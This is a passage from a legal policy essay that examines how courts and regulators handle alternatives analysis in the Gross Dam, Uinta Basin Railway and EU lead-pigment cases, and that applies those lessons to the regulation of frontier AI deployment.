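Dates can show that an agency wrote its analysis after making the decision. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) summarizes a Ninth Circuit ruling on federal fisheries authorities who agreed to support the Makah Tribe's request for a whaling quota before they finished their environmental assessment. According to Quimbee's brief of the same case, the government signed an agreement with the tribe in 1996 and a new whaling agreement on 13 October 1997, four days before it issued the final assessment. The Ninth Circuit ruled the assessment untimely and inadequate.

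Kanatas and Smith explain in *The Heart of the Matter* that the regulations told agencies not to commit resources before a final decision in ways that prejudiced the choice of alternatives. A court can check this by comparing the date of the first binding commitment with the date of the analysis. That commitment would probably be the contract for the benefits office, but it is harder to identify for a developer, because a promise to a major customer could commit the company to a release months before it is announced.

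### An analysis that passed

Challengers often lose these arguments. In the D.C. Circuit's *Healthy Gulf v. FERC* (2024), environmental groups challenged a Louisiana terminal that would liquefy natural gas for export. They argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had not properly considered three alternatives, but the court found the agency's treatment of all three sufficient.

The groups wanted a more efficient type of power plant on the site. The Commission had found that such a plant would cut fuel use and emissions by less than 10 percent but would need more land, pushing the terminal into wetlands and the habitat of the eastern black rail, a marsh bird. The groups also proposed five storage tanks instead of six, which could have spared up to 2.3 acres of wetland. The Commission preferred six because the extra storage would let the terminal keep running when bad weather stopped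 ships from docking. The company had listed 33 weather closures of the nearby ship channel over eight months, and the terminal would have only one dock for gas carriers.

The Commission rejected the third alternative, carbon capture, as infeasible because there was nowhere nearby to store the carbon dioxide. Another company had proposed a storage site but had not yet obtained approval for it or built it.

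The groups objected that the Commission had not calculated exactly how much land the other power plant would need, or how much pollution the sixth tank would prevent by avoiding shutdowns. They also noticed that it had favored wetlands over air quality when it rejected the power plant, but did the reverse when it rejected the five-tank design. The court replied that the Commission needed only enough information for a reasoned choice, not such precise figures, and could weigh the same concerns differently when the facts differed.

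Unlike the BLM's claim about replacement coal, each rejection rested on a fact about the project that opponents could dispute, such as the 33 closures. The standard is still fairly low, and the court let the Commission rely on facts from the company seeking the permit. The groups won on two other issues, the project's greenhouse gas emissions and its cumulative air pollution. The court sent the case back to the Commission but left the permit in force.

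Agencies win most NEPA appeals. Hudson's *NEPA Case Law—2020* reports that they won outright in 19 of the 24 that federal appeals courts decided that year, and Hudson's *NEPA Case Law (2022)* reports 21 of 27. These figures cover all NEPA claims, not just those about alternatives.

All of these rulings predate the Supreme Court's 2025 call for more deference to agencies, in a case about the Uinta Basin Railway. The Forest Service would probably have a better chance of defending its choice of options today. Deference would help the North Carolina highway agencies less, because they gave the public false information about what their baseline contained.

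## Gross Dam and the power to define a project's purpose

An agency judges alternatives against the project's stated purpose, so whoever writes that statement strongly influences which alternatives the agency rejects. This was at issue in a long dispute over a utility's plan to raise Gross Dam, near Boulder, Colorado. In 2024, a district judge held that the Army Corps of Engineers had defined the project's purpose unlawfully. An appeals court reversed her ruling in September 2026, after the utility had raised the dam.

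Gross Dam belongs to Denver Water, a public utility that serves about 1.5 million people. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026), the utility has two unconnected supply systems. The South System serves 90 percent of its customers, and the northern Moffat System serves the rest. In 2002, consultants forecast that demand would exceed supply by 2016. Denver Water also worried that a natural disaster or malfunction in the south could leave most of its customers short of water.

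The utility proposed to solve both problems by raising Gross Dam, part of the northern system, by 131 feet. The reservoir could then hold another 77,000 acre-feet of water (about 25 billion gallons), much of it piped through the mountains from tributaries of the Colorado River. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Petition for Review of Agency Action* (2024), the larger reservoir would flood about 400 acres, mostly forest, and the project would destroy more than 500,000 trees.

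### A duty to study and a duty to choose

Denver Water had to lay a new foundation in the creek below the dam. Placing rock or concrete in a stream or wetland requires a Corps permit under the Clean Water Act, and the utility applied for one in January 2003. NEPA required the Corps to study the alternatives and explain its decision, and the Clean Water Act also limited what the Corps could approve.

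The limit comes from Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidelines that impose a substantive duty on the Corps. It may issue a permit only for the "least environmentally damaging practicable alternative". If another practicable option would do less harm to the water and the life in it, the Corps must refuse the permit, unless that option would cause other serious environmental damage.

The guidelines also contain two presumptions against the applicant. If a project does not need to be in a wetland to serve its basic purpose, the Corps must presume that practicable sites exist elsewhere. (The district judge's order reverses this condition, applying it to projects that do need the wetland.) The Corps must also presume that practicable options outside wetlands would do less harm to aquatic life. Evidence in the record must "clearly" rebut each presumption, so an applicant can lose because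 that evidence is insufficient.

The EPA had already used the Clean Water Act to stop one Denver dam. In the 1980s, Denver Water and its suburban partners wanted to build Two Forks, a large dam on the South Platte River. The EPA's regional office recommended blocking it, partly because the record showed that less damaging practicable alternatives existed. According to the journalist Dan England, the head of the EPA vetoed the dam in November 1990.

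But how strict the rule is depends on the definition of "practicable". Under the guidelines, an option is practicable if it is available and workable, given its cost, technology and logistics, "in light of overall project purposes". An option that does not serve the project's purpose is not practicable, so the Corps can reject it without considering how much less harm it would do. The purpose statement therefore sets an adequacy threshold, and the applicant usually writes the first draft of that statement.

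### From 303 options to five

In its first public notice, in September 2003, the Corps listed four needs. Denver Water needed another 18,000 acre-feet a year that it could rely on in a drought. The other three concerned weaknesses in its network: the treatment plant in the north could run short of water in a dry year, the utility depended too heavily on its southern system, and it had little slack for breakdowns and repairs. The judge later summarized these needs as two aims, more water and a better balance between the northern and southern systems.

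Environmental groups asked the Corps to consider the two aims separately. One group, Colorado Trout Unlimited, pointed to a possible pipeline between the two systems, called Conduit X. A pipeline could improve the balance without a large dam, but it would not create any new water. A new source that fed only the South System would add water without improving the balance. Together, the two might meet both aims. But if a single project had to meet both, the Corps could reject each option because it met only one.

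The EPA gave the Corps the same warning, but the Corps kept the needs together. In its 2009 draft impact statement, it defined the purpose as developing 18,000 acre-feet a year of reliable new supply and delivering it to the northern treatment plant and customers upstream. It then narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | What the Corps did | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Collected possible sources, storage sites and other measures | 303 |
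| First screen | Removed those that failed the purpose or had another "fatal flaw" | 42 |
| Assembly | Combined the remaining pieces into complete projects that met the purpose | 34 |
| Cost screen | Removed projects above a cost limit | 14 |
| Environmental screen | Compared the damage to water, wetlands and other habitats | 5 |

All five finalists involved enlarging Gross Reservoir. Four would have enlarged it less than Denver Water wanted and made up the difference with other storage or water rights bought from farmers.

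The purpose statement directly removed only a minority of the options. Of the 261 that the Corps dropped in the first screen, 37 failed one of three explicit purpose tests: providing new water, supplying the northern system and being ready by 2016. Another 94 could not store enough water, and 58 would have required a new dam on a major waterway. But the purpose also shaped the assembly stage, because the Corps put together only projects that met it in full. Some of the 94 smaller options might have supplied part of the water, and in the offshore oil case Judge Leventhal told the Interior Department to consider that kind of partial substitute.

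The 2016 deadline is the hardest of these tests to defend. The EPA objected that an applicant's preferred schedule should not rule out otherwise available options. By the final impact statement in 2014, the utility's efforts to reduce the shortfall had delayed its expected date to 2022, but the Corps kept the results of the earlier screening. It issued the permit in 2017, a year after the deadline that had helped eliminate other options.

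### Two courts on one purpose

Save the Colorado and other environmental groups sued in 2018. Denver Water began construction in April 2022, and the courts did not settle which of them should hear the case until that September.

Judge Christine Arguello ruled for the groups in October 2024. She held that the Corps had violated NEPA by merging "two conceptually distinct project purposes", according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite*. The same error undermined the Clean Water Act finding. The Corps had to show clearly that no less damaging option was practicable, but in its record it did not rule out options that would have left wetlands alone.

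Part of the argument concerned two phrases in the guidelines, "basic purpose" and "overall project purposes". The Corps gave them different meanings and used them at different points in its review. The EPA, which had written the guidelines, replied that they meant the same thing, and that using the Corps's distinction as a rigid screen would break the rules. It invited the Corps to explain why Denver Water's needs were not independent. According to Arguello, the Corps never did. It instead emphasized that it had checked the need for 18,000 acre-feet in the north, relying on two memoranda from Denver Water and three reports by a consulting firm. A demand forecast can show that a city needs water, but not that the same project has to rebalance the network.

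Arguello also found it ironic that Denver Water called every version of a link between the systems impracticable, because it had built equipment to pump treated water from south to north in past emergencies.

In April 2025, she canceled the permit. ELR's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite* (2025) lists the Corps' required next steps, including redefining the purpose and considering the alternatives it had eliminated without analysis. She also barred Denver Water from enlarging the reservoir and temporarily stopped work on the dam, although stays from her own court and the Tenth Circuit let it continue.

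By then the old dam was partly dismantled, and the new one stood at 280 feet of a planned 471. *Order on Permanent Injunction Regarding Dam Construction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) describes a hearing on whether it was safe to leave the dam unfinished. The groups' expert considered the risk over the next two years negligible. A federal dam-safety engineer warned that a failure could send floodwater into parts of Boulder and Greeley and kill people. Arguello let Denver Water finish the dam, noting that nobody had shown further work on the structure would harm the environment. The ban on enlarging the reservoir stayed in place. Denver Water finished raising the dam in 2026 for about $600 million, though the groups' lawyer put the cost at more than $800 million.

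The Tenth Circuit reversed her on 15 September 2026. Judge Timothy Tymkovich wrote that the Corps may include "multiple related purposes" when it defines what a project is for. On that view, the Corps does not have to weigh the smaller environmental effects of a pipeline that brings no new water, because the pipeline does not meet the project's purpose. The court applied the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard to both laws and said that NEPA claims call for even more deference.

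There is a good argument for treating the needs as one. Supplying more water only to the south would have increased the utility's dependence on its vulnerable side. According to Inside Climate News' *Can a Dam Expansion Hold Back Climate Considerations on the Colorado River?*, Denver Water's lawyer told the court that the northern system could run out in a year if the South System failed. One large project can also do less damage than two smaller ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026) summarizes a brief arguing that Arguello exceeded a judge's role under NEPA and misread the Corps's regulations.

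Still, "related" is a weak limit, since almost any two things an organization wants are related in some way. An agency could take the link between two needs into account without letting it eliminate options, by listing the needs separately and comparing the single project with packages of smaller ones. The comparison would show whether the dam was cheaper and less damaging than a pipeline plus a separate source of water. If it was not, the Clean Water Act did not allow the Corps to approve the dam.

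The finished dam may also have affected the outcome. Denver Water argued that the case was moot because the permitted work was complete. The court disagreed because a new review could still reduce some of the harm. At the July hearing, though, Tymkovich had said, "It's water over the dam, because it's built," and added that he thought costs and climate change were "off the table now". The written opinion did address both, and nobody can tell how much the finished dam influenced the judges. Judge Wright had warned of this kind of pressure in the breeder case.

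### Cost and climate

The Corps rejected 20 of the 34 assembled projects because of cost. It roughly estimated each project's cost from its main elements, such as the length of its tunnels and pipelines. It did not estimate the cost of permits or of repairing environmental damage, and it added 50 percent to every estimate to cover unknowns. It then converted the totals into a relative index and rejected every project that scored above 5.0.

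Adding the same percentage to every project leaves their relative costs unchanged, so the method could not detect when a dam needed expensive environmental repairs and a pipeline needed few. Arguello ordered the Corps to use a cost measure it could support. The appeals court found that the method was not arbitrary or capricious (Booth, 2026, *Denver Water can finish and fill Gross Reservoir, US appeals court rules*). A rough method is easier to accept in an early screen than in a final choice, but here the early screen permanently eliminated most of the remaining options.

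The dispute over climate change was about whether the chosen project would work. Denver Water plans to fill the new space in wet years, under a 1945 water right it has never used. If the rivers shrink, there may be too little surplus to store. The groups' lawyer compared the project to "a giant bathtub" with probably no water to fill it.

The Corps discussed warming in general terms but declined to estimate its effect on the rivers because it considered the available models unreliable. Arguello thought that uncertainty did not excuse the omission. She wrote that the Corps should at least have considered whether each option would still be practicable if the effects it had described came about. The Tenth Circuit answered that the Corps had evaluated the models and reasonably explained why it rejected them. The Corps had also cited research that found no consistent trend in the Colorado River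 Basin's annual precipitation over a century.

Arguello's minimum requirement seems fair, because the Corps could have met it without a forecast. It could have assumed a drop in river flow of, say, a fifth and checked which options still delivered the water. The appeals court's ruling means that the Corps had adequate reasons for its approach, but it doesn't show that the reservoir will fill. An AI developer could leave a similar gap in its record by testing thoroughly whether a weaker model fails at a task while assuming that the frontier model succeeds.

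### How narrow is too narrow

Courts have long said that an agency may not define a project's purpose in unreasonably narrow terms. Arguello cited the standard authority for this, *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), but the agency won that case. Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline, wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to the airport in Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and thereby support the local economy. Airports in other cities could not serve that goal, and the FAA studied only two options in depth: approving the Toledo airport's expansion and doing nothing.

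Clarence Thomas, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote the majority opinion upholding this choice. He accepted that an agency cannot define its goals so narrowly that only one option can meet them, but thought the agency should consider what the applicant wants and what Congress has authorized the agency to do. He found the FAA's goal reasonable. Judge James Buckley dissented on this point and would have required the FAA to look at sites outside Toledo and check for itself whether Burlington had good reasons for rejecting them.

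Buckley's concern applies with more force to Gross Dam, because an applicant gains more from the choice of purpose under the Clean Water Act than under NEPA. A narrow purpose saves an agency some analysis under NEPA, but it can allow a project that the Clean Water Act would otherwise forbid.

Challengers sometimes win. Twelve days after Arguello's ruling, the Tenth Circuit found a purpose statement unduly narrow in *Western Watersheds Project v. Vilsack* (2024), though its order does not bind later courts. Tymkovich was one of the three judges. The case concerned prairie dogs on the Thunder Basin National Grassland in Wyoming. Ranchers treat them as pests, but the endangered black-footed ferret eats them and lives in their burrows. In 2020, after plague had killed most of the prairie dog colonies, the Forest Service cut its target for colonies from 33,000 acres to 10,000 and allowed more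 poisoning and shooting.

The agency's stated purposes included conserving species at risk and keeping the ferret's return possible. But it also wrote that it needed to "increase the availability of lethal prairie dog control tools". Every option it studied, apart from leaving the old plan in place, expanded both poisoning and shooting. One proposal would have provided 20,495 to 47,931 acres of colonies as ferret habitat. The agency declined to study it in detail because a higher target "would not meet the purpose and need".

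The Forest Service had written its preferred method into its purpose statement, while Denver Water's statement specified how much water it needed and where, but did not mention a dam. That difference may help explain why the Forest Service's statement failed and Denver Water's survived. The Thunder Basin order also came before the Supreme Court's 2025 call for more deference, and that case involved no outside applicant's goals. Still, a purpose can favor one method without naming it. Every option that remained after the Corps's screening would have changed Gross Dam.

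The benefits office could define its purpose too narrowly in two ways. If it wants a system to answer claimants' questions but states its purpose as buying "a state-of-the-art assistant", every weaker model fails by definition, and the office never has to test one. If the purpose is to "answer benefit queries accurately", the office can put the same 500 questions to a frontier model, last year's model and its own phone staff, and count the wrong answers. But it could still narrow that purpose by adding tasks. If the same system must also translate medical records and draft appeal letters, a small model that only answers questions no longer qualifies, even if the office could buy separate tools for the other two jobs. The office should therefore have to list each task and explain why one system must do them all.

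## The Uinta Basin Railway and what courts demand since 2025

On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with environmental reviews in its decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition et al. v. Eagle County, Colorado, et al*. The case was about a railway's environmental effects, and nobody disputed the alternatives, but the Court's language covers alternatives too. The Tenth Circuit upheld the Gross Dam permit a little over a year after the decision. Congress and the White House have also loosened the written rules.

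### The railway and the oil

The Uinta Basin in northeastern Utah holds large reserves of waxy crude, a thick oil that producers truck over mountain passes in heated tankers. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway connecting the basin to the national network, so that trains could carry the oil to Gulf Coast refineries. In 2020 they applied to the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways.

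The Board held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published its final EIS in August 2021. The Court's majority said the EIS was more than 3,600 pages long. Three justices who wrote separately said the report itself was 600 pages and the rest was appendices and replies to comments. The Board compared routes and studied the damage to wetlands, wildlife and air quality. It approved the railway that December.

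The Surface Transportation Board did not fully analyze the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. It estimated that the extra oil could cause emissions equal to 0.04 to 0.1 percent of the global total, and the upper figure is about what Sweden emits. But it said it had no power over oil wells or refineries, and that a railway has to carry whatever cargo its customers bring.

Environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, sued. The oil trains would cross the county on an existing line beside the Colorado River. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have studied the drilling and refining more closely because it could foresee them. The court canceled both the EIS and the approval.

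The Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The majority held that the law concerns the project at hand, so the Board could leave out the effects of separate projects, especially ones it did not regulate. It also held that the D.C. Circuit had not deferred enough to the Board.

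### How far the deference reaches

Judges still decide for themselves what NEPA's terms mean, such as "detailed" in the requirement for a "detailed" statement. But how much detail a particular statement needs is mostly a question of fact, which Kavanaugh left to the agency.

He treated alternatives the same way. An agency has to decide what the options are and whether they are feasible, and he wrote that judges must be at their "most deferential" when reviewing predictions of this kind. They should not "micromanage" an agency's choices if these fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". If an agency studies three routes and opponents propose a fourth, the judge should ask only whether a reasonable agency could have left it out.

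Kavanaugh presented this as a return to older cases such as *Vermont Yankee*. An agency's decision must still be reasonable and reasonably explained. It is hard to say whether courts would now accept the Bureau of Land Management's claim about replacement coal. The claim was a prediction, which favors the agency, but the agency's own evidence contradicted it.

The ruling also says that a court does not necessarily have to cancel an approval when the EIS is deficient, "at least absent reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project" after adding more to the study. Kavanaugh's example was an EIS that considered too narrow a range of effects.

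This test works poorly when an agency has failed to consider an alternative. An agency that had studied a better route might still have approved the railway, but on that route. If a judge asks only whether the agency would have rejected the project, opponents could prove that it ignored a much better option and still lose. The test also favors agencies that have clearly made up their minds, since more study is least likely to change their decisions. A law for AI could avoid both problems by having judges ask whether considering the missing option could reasonably have changed the choice.

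Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Under a 2004 precedent, *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, an agency does not have to study harm it has no legal power to prevent. The Board's statute favored approving new railways and required them to carry all goods, so the Board could not have rejected this one because of the oil. Sotomayor thought the majority relied too much on policy arguments, and she did not repeat its remarks about alternatives or deficient environmental impact statements. She also noted that an agency with more power to prevent harm has a greater duty to consider it.

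The two approaches could lead to different results for AI, because much of the harm from a frontier model would come through other people, such as a customer who builds a careless product or a criminal who misuses the model. A developer could cite the majority opinion and call their actions separate projects. Sotomayor's reasoning would make that difficult, because a developer can block abilities, choose its customers or withhold the model. A record that left out misuse would be of little use, since lower risk of misuse may be the main safety advantage of a weaker model. An AI statute should therefore specify that the record must cover foreseeable misuse by others.

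### The wording Congress chose in 2023

The original law required agencies to discuss "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress rewrote this requirement in June 2023, in a law that also raised the debt ceiling. Legal Planet's *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments* points out that section 102(2) now contains three slightly different provisions on alternatives.

| Subsection | What the agency must study | Limits |
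|---|---|---|
| C(iii), rewritten in 2023 | "a reasonable range of alternatives", as part of an EIS | They must be technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need |
| F, added in 2023 | "technically and economically feasible alternatives" | No mention of purpose, and no indication of what they are alternatives to |
| H, kept from the older law | "appropriate alternatives to recommended courses of action" | Only for proposals with unresolved conflicts over the use of resources |

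Subsection C(iii) requires less than the 1978 regulation, under which agencies had to evaluate "all reasonable alternatives". The subsection's feasibility test resembles the one in *Vermont Yankee*. Its purpose test codifies the rule that let the Army Corps eliminate many options at Gross Dam. The purpose test may also weaken Judge Leventhal's ruling on partial substitutes, since an agency can say that an option supplying half the energy does not meet the need.

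The same clause requires agencies to analyze any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. This requirement is an odd fit, because doing nothing almost never meets a project's purpose. It is also one-sided, because it omits the environmental benefits of doing nothing. Under similar wording, the state benefits office would have to describe the harm its backlog causes but not the errors it would avoid by not deploying the frontier model.

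According to Legal Planet, there are signs that Congress meant subsection F to replace subsection H and left H in by mistake. Subsection F also seems to require agencies to study options that do not serve the proposal's goals, although subsection C(iii) excludes such options. An opponent whose option was excluded under C(iii) could therefore try to rely on F. *Seven County* would not automatically defeat that argument, because courts interpret statutes themselves. The agency would still have wide discretion over which options were feasible.

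Under another provision, agencies need not do new research unless it is "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and its cost and duration are reasonable. Congress put this rule in the part of the law about whether to write a short assessment or a full EIS, where alternatives are irrelevant. The rule would make sense for AI, though. The benefits office could test last year's model on 500 old claims at little cost, but it should not have to train a new narrow model just for comparison.

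The amendments also set page limits and deadlines. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, an EIS may run to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and the agency has two years to finish it. An environmental assessment, which is shorter, is limited to 75 pages and one year. An agency can extend a deadline in writing after consulting the applicant. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* adds that a project's sponsor can go to court to enforce a deadline.

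Agencies can move technical material into appendices, so the page limits are less strict than they seem. Even by the concurring justices' count, though, the Uinta report would have been twice as long as the higher limit allows.

### After the binding regulations

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to rescind its NEPA regulations and issue nonbinding guidance, according to the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects*. The council withdrew the regulations that spring. Agencies now follow the statute, court decisions and their own procedures.

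Several departments, including Interior, Energy and Agriculture, issued new procedures in the summer of 2025. Their rules on alternatives largely repeat the 2023 statute, which requires a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. Interior and Energy moved most of their procedures out of formal regulations and into handbooks, which they can change more easily.

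The government-wide rule on alternatives that Selbst adapted for algorithms no longer exists. Anyone adapting it for frontier AI today would be wise to put the details in the statute, because a new president can withdraw regulations much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### Congress and the Guam case

Congress has since passed another permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reports that four senators introduced it on 30 September 2026 and that it affects reviews under NEPA, the Clean Water Act and other statutes. The Senate passed it on 20 November, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker by the advocacy group More Than Just Parks. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026).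 The White House celebrated the bill's arrival on the President's desk in a release dated 2 December, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, warned that the bill would leave opponents only 150 days to sue over a project, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). That might be enough time to spot a missing option, but it could be too short to uncover a false baseline like the one in North Carolina.

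The Supreme Court is considering when an agency must do a review. The Air Force wants to keep burning and detonating old munitions at Tarague Beach in Guam, above the aquifer that supplies most of the island's drinking water. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Poised to Opine on Threshold for Administrative Procedure Act Review* explains that local regulators first permitted this in 1982 and that the Air Force applied for another renewal in 2021. Prutehi Guåhan, a local environmental group, argues that the Air Force should have complied with NEPA before applying. A district judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it.

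In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide two questions in *Dept. of Air Force v. Guahan* (2026). One is whether a permit application is a final action that opponents can challenge in court. The other is whether the Air Force has to follow NEPA at all, given that the hazardous-waste law has its own environmental review.

Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court* (2026) describes the argument on 7 October. The government's lawyer said the plan was a "moving target" until regulators acted on the application. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether that meant nobody could ever challenge the Air Force's decision. Justice Kavanaugh thought it would be "completely counterintuitive" to finish the permitting process before starting a NEPA review. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to rule that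 the group had sued too early. A brief search found no decision by early December.

The second question has more to do with alternatives. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the group's side points out that the hazardous-waste law, unlike NEPA, does not usually require anyone to evaluate alternatives. If the Air Force wins on this question, a specialized safety review could replace the general one without anyone having to consider whether there is a better option. An AI law could have the same gap if it exempted any developer that had already written a safety case.

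### What the process costs and achieves

Most figures on NEPA's burdens predate these changes. The Council on Environmental Quality published reviews of EIS length and timing in 2020. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), the legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race examined 1,499 federal court opinions on NEPA. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, studied 387 appeals in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024).

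| Measure | Years | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a final EIS | 2013–2018 | Average 661 pages, median 447 | Council on Environmental Quality |
| Time to complete an EIS | 2010–2018 | Average 4.5 years, median 3.5 | Council on Environmental Quality |
| NEPA decisions that led to a lawsuit | 2001–2013 | About 1 in 450 | Ruple and Race |
| Appeals that agencies won | 2013–2022 | About 80 percent | Breakthrough Institute |

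Hudson's counts for 2020 and 2022 are close to the Breakthrough Institute's result.

Critics emphasize delay. The Republican-led House Natural Resources Committee (2024) wrote in a memo that lawsuits over impact statements take an average of 4.2 years to resolve. The Breakthrough Institute reported the same number, but for the time from the publication of a review to the end of an appeal. That period includes the months before anyone sued, and the average leaves out cases that ended in a lower court, so a typical lawsuit probably takes less than 4.2 years.

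Defenders can point out that lawsuits are rare. When the House was considering an earlier permitting bill in 2025, Earthjustice and the League of Conservation Voters called it a "persistent myth" that NEPA reviews are the main cause of permitting delays, according to Latitude Media's *House passes SPEED Act, a first step toward broader permitting reform*. The time an EIS takes can also include time the agency spends waiting for money, another permit or changes to the applicant's plans.

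But the figure of 1 in 450 makes the burden look smaller than it is. Most of the decisions it counts are routine ones that agencies exempt from detailed study, while large projects are much more likely to end up in court. The threat of a lawsuit also affects projects that nobody challenges. Kavanaugh argued in *Seven County* that intrusive judges had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to write ever longer statements. The Uinta railway shows how long a lawsuit can delay a project, since construction had not begun more than three years after the Board approved it.

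Critics also take the win rate as evidence that most challenges are weak and serve mainly to cause delay, while defenders take it as evidence that agencies do careful work because they expect someone to check it. Both could be right. The rate alone isn't enough to tell, because opponents choose which cases to bring and agencies may abandon or change their weakest projects before a judge sees them.

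There is less evidence on whether NEPA improves decisions. The studies Mandelker reviewed concerned the whole process, and a brief search found none that isolated the effect of comparing alternatives. That effect would be hard to measure because the most useful comparison may happen before anything is published, such as when an engineer moves a road because a route through a wetland would be hard to defend. A researcher who compared only the published proposal with the final decision would miss that change.

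Critics can cite the Wyoming coal leases, which survived a court-ordered rewrite, but some developers do reduce damage to avoid a full EIS. On balance, the evidence supports a modest benefit, at a high cost for large projects.

Those costs are a poor guide to the cost of an alternatives record for AI. An EIS has to cover everything from fish to traffic noise, and none of the figures shows the cost of the alternatives section separately. A developer already tests its new model against older ones, so it would already have much of the data for the comparison. Comparing how people might misuse each model would cost far more, because ordinary performance tests do not measure that.

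## Lead pigments and the European duty to show there is no substitute

NEPA directly binds only federal agencies, but private firms release most frontier models. REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, applies an alternatives duty to companies. Those that want to keep selling certain dangerous substances must show that no suitable substitute exists. This duty is substantive, like the Clean Water Act's rule on practicable alternatives, so a company that fails to show this must stop selling the substance.

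### How authorization works

The European Commission keeps a list of substances that nobody may sell or use without authorization. Most of them cause cancer, harm reproduction, or persist in the environment and build up in living things. Each has a "sunset date" on which the ban begins. A company that applies for authorization at least 18 months before that date may keep selling or using the substance until the Commission decides.

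The applicant must submit a safety report and an analysis of alternatives, which covers the risks of each alternative and whether the applicant could feasibly switch to it. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then assess the application, and the public can submit evidence about substitutes. The Commission makes the decision together with the member states.

An applicant can succeed in two ways. If it shows that the risk is "adequately controlled", which generally means keeping exposure below a known safe level, the Commission must grant the authorization even if a safer substitute exists. If it cannot, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that there is no suitable alternative. Authorizations are temporary, so the company has to make its case again later. A safety case for an AI model has the same limitation as the first route, since it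 can succeed even if a safer model is available.

### The 2016 authorization

The leading case concerned two pigments, lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red. Manufacturers put them in paints and plastics for bridges, cranes, warning signs and road markings because the colors are bright and durable. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, notes that lead can damage children's brain development and that chromium VI can cause lung tumors. The ban on unauthorized sales began on 21 May 2015.

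The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) recounts how DCC Maastricht, the European arm of the Canadian firm Dominion Colour Corporation, applied in November 2013 to keep selling both pigments for six uses. One participant in the public consultation said that substitutes for all six were available on the European market under certain conditions. Two member states and Norway said their road paint contained no lead chromates, and one of those member states had banned them from road markings 20 years earlier.

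The Commission approved the application in September 2016, after 23 member states voted in favor and three, including Sweden, voted against. It limited sales to 3,000 tonnes a year. The European Commission (2016) admitted "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives" for four of the uses, so it set an earlier review. It also allowed customers to use the pigments only where nothing else could perform as they needed, and gave them until June 2017 to send ECHA detailed proof of that need.

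### Who had to prove what

Sweden sued, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the authorization in March 2019. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in February 2021.

The applicant bears the burden of proving that there is no suitable alternative. The Commission must check the applicant's claims against evidence from others and any it gathers itself, and it must refuse authorisation if the applicant still has not met that burden. This is close to the reverse of *Vermont Yankee*, where the objectors lost partly because they had not made a specific case for energy conservation.

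The Commission argued that the General Court had demanded an impossible level of certainty, since new information can overturn any scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the Commission may tolerate negligible doubts, provided it has examined enough reliable evidence in detail, but that it may not rely on untested assumptions.

The Commission's own conditions counted against it. It had limited the pigments to cases where customers needed them, which only repeated the legal test. It had also asked customers for proof after the approval, when it should have had that evidence beforehand. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not release a frontier model on the condition that customers switch to a smaller one whenever it would be good enough.

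### How much performance a substitute may lose

The Commission accepted that substitutes were on the market but said they did not perform as well. It argued that it had set the acceptable loss of performance at zero and that no substitute met this standard. The Court of Justice held that such a threshold would be unlawful. REACH is meant to get companies to replace dangerous substances, and they will rarely do so if the replacement has to be at least as good in every respect.

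This matters for AI because a new frontier model will nearly always beat its predecessor at something. Suppose that in the benefits office's test, the frontier model wrongly rejects 10 of 500 claims and last year's model wrongly rejects 12. A threshold of zero would rule out the older model automatically, whereas without that threshold the office would have to explain why two more errors matter. It might have a good explanation, since each error could cost a disabled person their income.

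The court did not say how much loss of performance is acceptable. The Commission was right that someone has to decide this before judging whether a substitute is suitable. The answer should vary by use, because a duller yellow matters less on a tractor than on a warning sign.

The 2019 judgment also required regulators to ask whether suitable alternatives were available in general, not just to the applicant, which they had not done before, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020). In a later decision on chromium, the European Commission (2022) said that a suitable alternative should be safer, available, and technically and economically feasible. If one is available in the EU but is not feasible for the applicant or its customers, the Commission may still grant an authorization if the applicant submits a plan to switch. A similar rule for AI could give the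 benefits office a year to move to a narrower system instead of making it stop immediately.

### Sales during the lawsuit

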